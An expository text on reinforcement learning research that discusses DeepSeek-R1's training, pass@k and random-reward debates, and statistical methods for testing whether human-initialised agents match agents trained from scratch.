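If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the answers are all wrong or all correct, every A is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

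During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. However, the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of curated examples. R1-Zero supplied the original solutions, and a filter kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others in the same style, and people checked the results. The examples therefore combined a human style with solutions that reinforcement learning had already found.

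R1 then went through a round of reinforcement learning, more supervised training and a second round of reinforcement learning. The table gives its percentage scores at three points in training.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after curated examples | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese maths olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
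| Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero and the final R1 have almost equal scores on the AIME, but the final R1 had two more stages of training after its first round of reinforcement learning. R1 before those two stages is a fairer comparison. That version was behind R1-Zero in mathematics and science, ahead in programming, and far ahead in following instructions. It had nearly all of its lead in following instructions before reinforcement learning began.

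The curated examples may not have caused the lower maths scores. Late in training, R1-Zero could write answers of up to 65,536 tokens, twice the limit in R1's first round, and its performance jumped when the limit rose. R1's training also rewarded keeping to one language, which the researchers found slightly reduced performance. The AIME has only 30 questions, so the 3.9-point gap is little more than one question, but the 14.2-point gap on the Chinese olympiad is harder to dismiss.

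Curated solutions helped smaller models much more. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps scored 47.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME. A Qwen model of the same size scored 72.6 per cent after learning from 800,000 examples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning of its own. Copying a stronger model in this way is called distillation. It spared the smaller model a lot of exploration, but only because DeepSeek had already done that exploration when training the larger one.

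### New solutions or more reliable ones?

R1-Zero may have improved because it learned to solve problems the base model could not, or because training increased how often it solved problems that the base model already solved occasionally.

Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

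1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. The table shows how training could raise the score for one attempt while reducing it for 256 attempts.

| Model | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made this model far better for a user who wants one answer. But it has also ended the model's rare successes on problem B, so the model now solves fewer problems when it gets many attempts.

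Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell.

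With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. In a set of school-level word problems, the base model had solved 25 of these, and 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where the code has to pass every test.

Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model. They used perplexity,

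exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) ),

where x is the problem and y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the answer. A low value means that the base model gives each token a high probability on average. The trained model's answers had low perplexity, and Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce its reasoning.

This is the weakest part of their case. The test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity averages over the whole answer, so it can barely register a single unlikely step. If one crucial token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 0.001, it raises the perplexity by less than 1 per cent, yet the base model would take that step only once in a thousand attempts.

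Distillation had a different effect from reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's solutions beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed. This training seems to have taught it ways of solving problems that it rarely or never produced before.

Penalising the model for moving away from its starting policy did not preserve the range of problems the base model could solve. Training with a small penalty gave a similar pass@1 to training without one, but a much lower pass@128. This is surprising, since such penalties protected useful behaviour in NetHack and StarCraft II. It suggests that a penalty can keep a policy close to its start on average without protecting its rare successes.

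Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the result. ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, trained for longer and reached the opposite conclusion. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL expanded what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, especially puzzles involving letters arranged in two dimensions. The disagreement continued in 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, whose full title claims gains "beyond the base model".

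Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so it can produce any solution given enough attempts. But an ability that appears once in a million attempts is useless to a user and almost useless for training. Making it work every time is a large practical change, even if the model could technically produce the solution before.

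### Problems with no successes to learn from

Sun and colleagues tested a starting model that had no measurable success on its task. They adapted Manufactoria, an old puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by their coloured tape. The model had to write the factory as a program in a language the researchers had invented, so it could not have seen solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept tapes containing a particular sequence of colours.

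The starting model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because all the answers in each group received a reward of 0.

The researchers then gave partial credit, so a program that passed six of ten tests earned 0.6 instead of 0. This helped for about 100 steps before progress stalled, with fewer than 1 per cent of programs passing every test. They switched back to the strict reward, and little seemed to happen for some 450 steps. Then the success rate climbed abruptly, and the trained model eventually solved the whole test set.

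A starting model with a pass@128 of zero may still be able to succeed on rare attempts. If the researchers made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, a model that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts would have had about a 28 per cent chance of failing every time. At that success rate, a training run with 768 programs per step would find a correct one about every 13 steps. Still, the result shows that reinforcement learning can do much more than make an already common solution slightly more reliable.

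Partial credit played the same role as a reward at every step in the corridor. It added guidance through the reward, so the researchers did not need to demonstrate a solution.

Practice on easier puzzles could also get the model started, but only if they were closely related to the target puzzles. After some basic training, practice on another pattern-matching family led to near-complete success on the target puzzles. Practice on puzzles about comparing numbers did not, although the two families were similarly difficult. Partial credit also had limits, since the model's partial scores on a harder family rose slightly but it never produced a complete solution.

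In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It learned skills such as handling a rotating box or gravity in separate problems, then solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none before training. But it stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of solution, such as recognising starting conditions that make the motion repeat. Training seems to have helped the model combine skills more readily than find new kinds of solution.

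### Better starts that did not last

Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve the ranking of starting models, so the one with the highest score may not be the best choice. The three runs in *Beyond Corrected Actions* used a 4-billion-parameter model that handled airline and retail customer service. Before reinforcement learning, the base model completed 47.8 per cent of its tasks, the version that had copied solutions 53.3 per cent, and the version trained on critiques of its own mistakes 60.3 per cent.

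After 300 steps of GRPO, the version that had copied solutions was no better than the base model on new tasks, although it earned more reward on the training tasks. The version trained on critiques finished about 5 points ahead of both and matched the base model's best result after only about 60 steps.

The researchers suggest that copying taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks. Reinforcement learning used the same tasks, so it could have strengthened those patterns without improving the model's general ability. The critiques dealt with the model's own mistakes, which it was likely to repeat on new tasks.

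The result is only suggestive because it comes from one small model, with a single run from each start. The stronger model also saw the reference solutions when it wrote the critiques. That probably explains only a small part of the advantage, since critiques written without them still gave a score of 57.7 per cent before reinforcement learning. The researchers did not run reinforcement learning from that weaker start.

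Copying a capable model can make the starting policy worse. In an online shopping task, three smaller models were trained to copy a stronger one that succeeded 53.1 per cent of the time. Their success rates fell from between 24 and 43 per cent to between 15 and 19 per cent, because they had learned to keep searching for products but not when to stop and buy one.

DeepSeek's results show a similar reversal. R1-Zero started reinforcement learning from the base model, which scored 15.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, while R1 started its first round at 59.0 per cent after training on the curated examples. R1 still finished that round slightly behind R1-Zero, but the comparison is uncertain because the two runs differed in answer length and reward.

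A model that starts with a lower score can have more to learn from. Suppose one model scores 50 per cent because it always solves half of its training problems and never solves the rest. Another scores 25 per cent because it solves every problem a quarter of the time. Under GRPO, the first model learns nothing, because every group of answers is either all right or all wrong. The second has both right and wrong answers in about 99 per cent of its groups of 16.

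The two models have the same average score, but pass@16 is 50 per cent for the first and 99 per cent for the second. This may not be what happened in either experiment, but it shows that a score from a single attempt is a poor guide to how much a starting policy can improve.

### Improvement under random rewards

All of these comparisons assume that the model improves because the reward identifies good answers. In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved when the rewards were random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that random rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Under random rewards, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

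*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports finding the same contrast between Qwen and Llama in a replication. Rewarding incorrect answers also raised the Qwen model's score.

A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so its effects should cancel out over many updates. One explanation for why they don't is that PPO and GRPO limit how far each update can move a token's probability. If the limit is a fifth of the current probability, a token at 0.9 can't be stopped from rising, because its upper limit is 1.08, but it can be stopped from falling below 0.72. Random updates can therefore favour tokens that are already likely. If the model's usual way of working is a good one, such as writing code to solve a problem, its score may rise. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that random rewards with this limit mainly change how varied the model's answers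 are.

Another explanation is that the Qwen model had memorised some of the test, MATH-500. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. On a test it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

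The starting score may also have understated the model's ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the Qwen base models did much worse on questions in the official chat format. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model getting used to the test format.

None of these explanations has settled the matter. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that considers the effect of the update limit too small to matter and finds gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* says its training problems were probably not in the Qwen model's training data. That doesn't rule out memorised test problems, on which the memorisation explanation depends.

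*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) uses random rewards to investigate what the starting model already knows. One experiment replaced the maths problems with random tokens. The effects of training differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens. The instruction contained no problem or answer, but it could still prompt useful behaviour for training to reinforce. Two starting models also changed by different amounts when they trained on the same answers and random rewards.

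A run with random rewards is a useful control, like the randomly initialised tree in Tambwekar and colleagues' study. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4, so only 7.7 points can be attributed to the correctness of the reward.

Memorisation also affects the argument about pass@k. A base model that has memorised a test can recall many of its answers given enough attempts, making its abilities look broader than they are. This can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, since they found the same pattern with a Llama model and with recent programming problems, but it weakens the evidence from Qwen models on older maths tests.

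DeepSeek-R1's progress is harder to attribute to memorised answers. DeepSeek's researchers tested it on the 2025 AIME, which appeared after its training, and it solved 75 per cent of the problems. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model without the long reinforcement learning on reasoning, solved about 22 per cent.

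## How should a claim that two agents match be tested?

Two agents match if their performance differs by no more than a margin that researchers chose in advance. An agent's score changes throughout training, so testing for a match starts with deciding what to compare.

### Measures of performance

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) surveys methods that carry knowledge from one task to another. Its measures work equally well for human-initialised policies. They include the initial advantage before training, the time to reach a chosen threshold, the final score, and the area under the learning curve, which plots score against practice. This area is the total reward the agent collects during training.

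Suppose two agents each train for 1,000 episodes. The human-initialised agent starts at 40 points, improves steadily to 80 over the first 400 episodes and then levels off. The agent trained from scratch starts at 0, improves steadily to 90 over the first 600 episodes and then levels off.

| Measure | Human start | From scratch | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 40 | 0 | human start |
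| Episodes to reach 60 | 200 | 400 | human start |
| Episodes to reach 85 | never | 567 | from scratch |
| Average score during training | 72 | 63 | human start |
| Final score | 80 | 90 | from scratch |

The average score is the area under the curve divided by the number of episodes. The result of the comparison also depends on how long training runs. If training had stopped after 533 episodes, both agents would have finished on 80 and appeared to match. If it had continued past 1,900 episodes, the agent trained from scratch would also have led on average score.

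The right measure depends on the use. A robot that works among people needs a good score before training, while an agent that practises in a simulator that takes little compute needs only a good final score. Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures because each has a weakness. A threshold can be arbitrary, for example, and it is often hard to tell whether an agent has stopped improving.

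They also describe the ratio of the extra area to the baseline's area. In the example, this is (72 − 63)/63, or 14 per cent. But adding 100 points to every episode would reduce it to about 6 per cent without changing how either agent behaves. In Highway, where the ordinary network's average score was negative, the ratio would make no sense.

The unit used to measure practice can also favour one agent. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running experiments, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend counting steps instead of episodes. In their example, one agent explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode, while another finds the goal in 100. The first agent may do very well in its second episode and appear to learn faster, although it has had about a hundred times as much practice.

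### Testing for a small difference

The lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that two agents match, though researchers often treat it as if it did. A significance test can miss a difference because there were too few runs, so by this standard a small, noisy experiment would be the easiest way to support a claim that two agents match.

A better test uses an interval for the difference d, which is the human-started agent's average score minus the baseline's. If the interval runs from L to U and the margin is δ, two claims are possible:

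- The human-started agent is not worse by more than the margin if L > −δ. This is a non-inferiority test.
- The two agents are equivalent if L > −δ and U < δ. This is an equivalence test.

Researchers usually use a 90 per cent interval for an equivalence test, which leaves a 5 per cent chance of error at each end.

The margin should reflect what matters in the task. In the grid version of Taxi, each extra step lowers the score by one point, so a margin of 1 allows one extra step per trip. Tambwekar and colleagues don't say what a one-point difference means in Highway, so a margin of 1 there is only an example.

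Their best scores in Highway were 10.00 ± 0.41 for the language tree and 9.81 ± 0.43 for the random tree. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.41² + 0.43²) = 0.59.

The 90 per cent interval is 0.19 ± 1.645 × 0.59, or about −0.79 to 1.17. This supports "not worse" but not "equivalent" with a margin of 1, and neither with a margin of 0.5. The calculation is only an illustration because it assumes unselected runs, whereas the language tree's score comes from the best five of 10 to 15 trees.

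In Taxi, the scores were 8.79 ± 0.17 and 8.26 ± 0.12, which gives an interval of 0.19 to 0.87 for the difference. The interval excludes 0, so a standard test would find a significant difference. It also lies within a margin of 1, so the trees would count as equivalent. These findings are compatible, since a difference can be real but too small to matter.

The Highway experiment had almost no chance of demonstrating equivalence. Its results were so noisy that two equally good trees would pass the test with a margin of 1 only about 3 per cent of the time. Tripling the number of runs would raise this to about 80 per cent.

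If researchers test an agent against five baselines and claim a match wherever the test succeeds, they have five chances to be wrong. Patterson and colleagues describe the simplest correction, which is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. A claim to match all five baselines doesn't need this correction because every test has to succeed.

### How selection raises a score

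Averaging only the best trees can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose ten trees are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution. On average, the best five will score 1.54, 1.00, 0.66, 0.38 and 0.12 standard deviations above the true mean, so their average will be about 0.74 standard deviations too high. For the best five of 15 trees, the figure is about 1.03.

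This selection effect could easily account for the language tree's lead in Highway. If the random tree's standard error of 0.43 came from five runs, as in the first version of the study, single runs had a standard deviation of about 0.96. With that spread, selection alone would add 0.7 to 1.0 points to the language tree's score, several times its lead of 0.19. Correcting for this would move the lower end of the interval to −1.5 or below, so the result would no longer support the claim that the language tree is "not worse" within a margin of 1 point. In Taxi, the same calculation gives 0.2 to 0.3 points, about half of the lead of 0.53.

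These estimates are rough because some descriptions may really have been better than others. If so, the selected trees' scores reflect more than luck, but they still overstate what an average description achieves.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using one set of runs for selection and reporting results from another. *RLiD* (2026), which describes a way to train language models to make decisions, used three training seeds. The first seed influenced the choice of training recipe, so the paper reports the two fresh seeds separately, at 91.3 ± 0.9 per cent. A less obvious problem is that test tasks can repeat training tasks. In *RLiD*, different puzzle seeds often produced the same puzzle, and 104 of the 124 distinct starting boards in the test also appeared in the pool of training puzzles.

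If users will in practice write a dozen descriptions and keep the best, researchers can test that whole procedure. The baseline should then get a dozen random trees and the same rule for choosing among them.

Taking the highest rolling reward is also a form of selection, and it favours erratic agents. Suppose two agents both have a true average of 8 throughout 5,000 episodes, but the standard deviation of their episode scores is 1 for one agent and 5 for the other. Averaging over 100 episodes divides these by 10, to 0.1 and 0.5. The 5,000 episodes contain 50 separate windows, and the highest of 50 normal draws is about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The steady agent's best 100-episode average will therefore be about 8.2 and the erratic agent's about 9.1. Including overlapping windows would raise both slightly.

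The agents are equally good, but one appears to lead by 0.9 points. A fairer method is to stop training at a planned time, freeze each policy and test it on new episodes.

### How many runs are enough?

If a score of 10.00 ± 0.41 gives the mean and standard error of five runs, the interval has only about a 63 per cent chance of containing the true mean. A 95 per cent interval needs 2.8 standard errors on either side, which would make the score 10.00 ± 1.14. With three runs, it needs 4.3 standard errors. Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors for this reason.

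These multipliers also assume that scores follow a roughly normal distribution. In one of Patterson and colleagues' tests, a DQN usually did well on a small navigation task but failed badly in about 5 per cent of runs, so a set of ten runs has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no failures. In their example of a set without failures, most of the calculated intervals missed the true average. Around 30 runs were enough for a good estimate here. They consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost any experiment.

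Rare failures matter especially here, because a human start may help mainly by preventing them. A median can hide this benefit. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results. Patterson and colleagues find it useful for summarising results across many games that vary widely in difficulty, but warn that on a single task it can discard the failures readers need to know about.

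Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. For example, researchers can give both agents the same simulated traffic and calculate the difference within each pair. If paired results had a correlation of 0.5, the same Highway scores would give an interval of −0.50 to 0.88 instead of −0.79 to 1.17. The trees would then pass the equivalence test with a margin of 1, if the selection problem is ignored.

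Pairing runs requires separate seeds for the agent and the environment. If they share a seed, a larger network uses more random numbers at initialisation, so the environment then generates different traffic for it than for a smaller network.

For language models, variation between runs can exceed the improvements researchers report. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on small maths tests varied by 5 to 15 points depending on the seed used to generate answers. Running the same model on different hardware changed its score on the 2024 AIME by up to 8 points. The paper recommends at least ten seeds for tests of this size.

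They then retested models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. Most of those that started from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did not improve on it significantly, although one, DeepScaleR, did. Reinforcement learning gave clearer gains when it started from base models. A model that has already learned from copied solutions seems to have less to gain from reinforcement learning.

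Even here, finding "no significant improvement" does not establish a match. On the 2024 AIME, the distilled model scored 28.7 per cent and Open-RS1, a retrained version of it, scored 28.9. With ten seeds each, the 90 per cent interval for the difference is roughly −4 to 4 points. This is enough to conclude that the models match to within 5 points, but not to within 3.3 points, the value of one question.

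The interval also applies only to the two trained models. Repeating the test shows how much a model's answers vary, but not how much the result would change if someone trained the model again. A claim about a training method needs several training runs, which take far more compute than repeating the test. *RLiD* makes the same distinction.

### A well-tuned baseline

More runs can't correct for a badly configured baseline. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues highlighted how strongly popular algorithms depend on their settings and code details. Engstrom and colleagues later attributed most of PPO's advantage over its predecessor to such details, so the refinements missing from Silva and Gombolay's version of PPO matter.

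Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known 2018 comparison in which the algorithm SAC beat an older one, DDPG, at making a simulated animal run. With 30 runs instead of the original five, SAC scored lower and varied more than in the published results. Its average came close to the published one when they added 10,000 random steps at the start, a feature they found in the code but not in the paper, and closer still when they reported only the best five of the 30 runs. This shows that selecting runs can produce such a result, though it doesn't prove that the original team did so.

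They then tuned DDPG properly. Without the initial random steps, it was competitive with SAC and probably better, so the original comparison had understated the baseline's performance.

The same could have happened to the ordinary network in Highway. To rule it out, researchers should try the same number of settings for each agent, because the best of 100 equally good settings will score about 2.5 standard deviations above average by luck, compared with 1.2 for the best of five. They should also tune each agent separately. A human-started agent may need small updates that preserve the behaviour it started with, while a randomly started one may need larger updates to learn at all, so settings that suit the first could make the second perform badly.

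Research on language models has had a similar problem with starting models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including the one on random rewards. For most of the papers, the researchers could not tell how much the training had helped, because the reported scores for the starting models were much lower than those the models' developers had reported.

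Both agents must also get the same number of attempts at each problem. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, criticise papers that give the trained model many attempts and the starting model only a few. When they retested published models under common conditions, several gains shrank or disappeared. One model's score on the 2024 AIME differed from the published figure by 7.9 points, though they caution that such gaps partly reflect different ways of averaging.

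They also show that a single score can miss a change in behaviour. On a set of factual questions, a 14-billion-parameter model left 1,136 unanswered, while a version trained with reinforcement learning to reason left 103. On the questions that both attempted, accuracy was 12.5 per cent for the first and 10.0 per cent for the second. A user who prefers no answer to a wrong one would not consider these models a match.

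Some claims of a match may hold only for particular models. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine several surprising claims, including that training on a single example can match training on a whole dataset. Their full title links the conflicting results to "model–task alignment", which suggests that the outcome depends on how well the model already suits the task.

### Counting human effort

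A fair comparison also has to include the time spent on the human initialisation. Taylor and Stone distinguish between total time, which includes earlier training, and target task time, which leaves it out as already spent. They suggest that total time may be more appropriate when a person guides the agent. Most of the methods in their survey relied on human guidance but were evaluated without counting the time spent on earlier training.

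The same choice arises when a person writes rules. A session in Silva and Gombolay's user study took 45 minutes. In that time, a robot that acts 20 times a second could take 54,000 steps, and a simulator running at 10,000 steps a second could take 27 million. If the person's rules save a million steps, they save far more time on the robot than they took to write, but less in the simulator. An hour of a person's time and an hour of a computer's time cost different amounts, so it is better to report them separately.

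The table lists what each side of the comparison should include.

| Cost | Human start | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| People's time | reading instructions, writing rules, recording demonstrations, making corrections | designing the reward, choosing the network and settings |
| Preparation | menu of questions, translator, hand-made features | hand-made features, aids to exploration |
| Environment steps | demonstrations, tests of early versions, practice | practice, including tuning runs |
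| Failures | rejected descriptions, discarded demonstrations, failed runs | failed runs |

Some of this human time is shared among users. Suppose researchers spend 40 hours writing a menu of questions and each user then spends 45 minutes on a policy. The total is 40.75 hours for a single user, but 1.15 hours each for 100 users. A paper should report the researchers' time and each user's time separately, so that readers can work out the total for their own case.

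Either agent can use hand-made features, such as "the passenger is to my west", so which agents get them affects what the comparison tests. Giving them to both agents tests the value of the person's strategy. Giving them only to the human-started agent tests the features and the strategy together, and the comparison should then count the work of designing the features.

An experiment on human-initialised policies can count a participant whose description produces no usable policy as a failure instead of removing them. Researchers in medical trials similarly often analyse everyone who was assigned a treatment, including those who stopped taking it. Tambwekar and colleagues left out descriptions that didn't match the worker's tree and made minor corrections to the rest. This was reasonable for building a training set, but a real user's description would arrive unchecked. Patterson and colleagues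 also advise researchers not to simply delete runs that break down during training or repeat them with a new seed.

### Results for all participants

The best participant's result shows what is possible, but it isn't a reliable guide to how other users will do. A paper should therefore report every participant's result and the share whose agents did worse than the baseline.

The number of participants also limits what the experiment can establish. If P people each supply a policy and researchers train each policy R times, the standard error of the average is

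√( σ_p² / P + σ_r² / (P × R) ),

where σ_p is the standard deviation between people and σ_r is the standard deviation between runs of the same person's policy. Suppose both are 2 points and there is enough computing time for 100 runs.

| People | Runs each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.28 |

Running more training on the same five people's policies would never reduce the standard error below 0.89, because the extra runs give no information about anyone else. Recruiting more people takes more human time, but it is the only way to find out how the method works for people in general. Two or three runs per person are still useful for telling whether a poor result came from the person's policy or from an unlucky run.

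### A reporting protocol

1. Before the main experiment, record the chosen measure, the amount of practice, the margin and what the margin means in the task. State whether the claim will be "not worse" or "equivalent".
2. Use a small pilot to estimate the noise, then calculate how many people and runs the test needs.
3. Compare the human-started agent with the same kind of agent given a random start, a well-tuned standard agent and the person's policy without training.
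4. Give all the trained agents the same inputs, actions, reward and number of environment steps, and try equally many settings for each.
5. Choose the settings on one set of seeds and report results from another. Use the same environment seeds for every agent.
6. Freeze each policy at the planned end of training and test it on new episodes.
7. Report the difference with its interval, the learning curves and the result of every participant and run, including failures.
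8. List the hours of human work, the number of demonstrations, the hand-made features and the discarded attempts beside the environment steps.

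## What does a match show about specification and exploration?

Suppose an experiment meets these standards and finds that a human-started agent matches one trained from scratch. It is tempting to conclude that telling an agent what to do can replace letting it find out. The argument goes like this:

1. The human-started agent matched the agent trained from scratch.
2. The agent trained from scratch earned its score by exploring.
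3. The human-started agent did not need that exploration.
4. The person's specification therefore replaced exploration.

An equivalence test can establish only that the scores match. Exploration may account for only part of the baseline's score, because researchers also chose its inputs, reward and architecture. In Highway, a tree with random rules did almost as well as one with human rules, while an ordinary network did much worse.

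The weakest claim is that the human-initialised agent did not need to explore. If both agents train with PPO for 5,000 episodes, both explore for that long. Equal final scores then mean that advice plus exploration did as well as exploration alone, but they don't show that advice replaced exploration. To show that, the human-initialised agent would have to reach the same score with less training, or with the same training but far fewer unfamiliar actions.

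It would be just as hasty to conclude that the advice was worthless, since a tie can arise in several ways.

### Rival explanations of a tie

| Explanation | Observations that would support it |
|---|---|
| The task is easy enough for both agents | The agent trained from scratch reaches its final score early, but falls behind when the reward is harder to find |
| Both agents have hit a ceiling | Both have the best possible score, and a harder version of the task separates them |
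| Training erased the human start | The human-started agent's score drops below that of its untrained policy, and protecting the start breaks the tie |
| The shared structure did the work | Random rules do as well as human rules, and an agent without the structure does worse |

More than one explanation can be true at once. A task can be easy and also have a low performance ceiling, like the grid version of Taxi, where no agent can beat the shortest route.

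Erasure is the hardest to detect from scores. Researchers could check for it by adding to the advice a preference that doesn't affect the score. Suppose two routes to the airport are equally long, and the person always takes the northern one. Agents trained from scratch should split about evenly between the routes. If nearly all the human-started agents still go north after training, some of the person's advice has survived.

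### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment would cross two factors, the start (human or random) and training (with or without). This gives four scores:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human start | H₀ | H₁ |
| Random start | R₀ | R₁ |

The protocol's rules on equal conditions and equal practice apply here too. The usual comparison uses only H₁ and R₁, but the other two scores help to explain the result.

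| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| H₁ equals R₁, and both are well above H₀ | Exploration was enough to reach this score, though the human start may have saved time |
| H₁ equals H₀, and both are well above R₁ | The person's policy was enough, and training added little |
| H₁ is well above both H₀ and R₁ | The agent needed both the human start and the training |
| H₁ is below H₀ | Training damaged the human policy |
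| H₁ is below R₁ | The human start kept the agent from finding a better policy |

Researchers should then repeat the experiment on tasks where the reward is progressively harder to find, because a tie at one level of difficulty is weak evidence about the others. In the corridor, an agent that acts at random for 10,000 episodes is almost certain to find the reward if there are 10 steps, but its chance falls to about 26 per cent with 15 steps and 1 per cent with 20. The same two agents could therefore tie in a short corridor and perform very differently in a longer one. That pattern would be good evidence that the human start supplies exploration that the random agent can't manage in the same number of episodes.

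Some results from the board game Diplomacy come close to this design. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, moving simultaneously. They have to form alliances, although in the "no-press" version they can't talk. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained agents by self-play, starting some from networks trained on human games and others from random networks. They tested each agent against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent that had learned from human games. An agent as good as its opponents would score 14.3 per cent.

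| Start | Before self-play | After 300,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| Random | not reported | 3.5% |

The human-initialised agent with further training did best, so both the initialisation and the training seem to have helped, though the gain from training is small compared with the uncertainty. The randomly initialised agent did worse partly because it explored poorly. A turn can offer more than 10^20 possible actions, and the agent considered only those its network proposed. A better way of finding new actions raised its score from 3.5 to 8.0 per cent after 60,000 more updates. DORA, the team's main agent trained from scratch, used this method for longer and reached 11.0 per cent.

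DORA still scored less than an equal share in the seven-player game, although the same method produced a strong agent for a two-player version. That agent averaged 78 per cent against top human players, after an adjustment for luck. Better exploration made up for the lack of human data in the two-player version, but it was not enough in the seven-player game.

### Why the two work together

DORA's method of exploration also helps to explain why specification and exploration are often complements. It takes an action that already looks good, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units and keeps the new version if it does better. In the two-player game, this raised the agent's Elo rating from 927 to 1,023, while trying random actions raised it only to 956. A person can supply a reasonable action, and in a huge space of actions, small changes to it are much more likely to work than actions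 chosen at random.

In one position, only two of more than 4 million possible actions would save Austria. An earlier version of the agent had not considered either, but human opponents quickly found them. The final agent learned the right move through training, so exploration did eventually find it.

Exploration can also correct flaws in a human-initialised policy. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) trained policies to copy a limited set of human games. With three players, these policies often used up all their lives, and they scored zero in 70.92 per cent of games. After reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from human play, they scored zero in 0.27 per cent.

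*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that policies trained to copy human experts tend to be weaker than the experts in games that need careful planning. Its method let the copied policy search ahead, with a penalty for straying from human moves. This made the agents stronger in chess, Go, Diplomacy and Hanabi. They still predicted people's moves at least as well as earlier methods did, so strengthening a policy copied from people doesn't have to make it less human-like.

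### Why the reward still has to be right

Human initialisation changes where training begins, but not which behaviour earns the most reward. If the reward favours something the person didn't want, enough training can move the agent towards it from any starting point.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), simulated cars earn 1 point for reaching a destination and lose 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. This reward does not require a car to drive forwards, stay in its lane or give way.

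The reward also favours haste because the learning algorithm discounts later rewards, so an agent that began with a person's patience would gain by becoming less patient. Agents trained on this reward alone finished their trips in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for agents that were also trained to stay close to human driving. If each step of delay reduced the value of the reward by 1 per cent, arriving after 38 steps would be worth 0.68 points and arriving after 64 would be worth 0.53.

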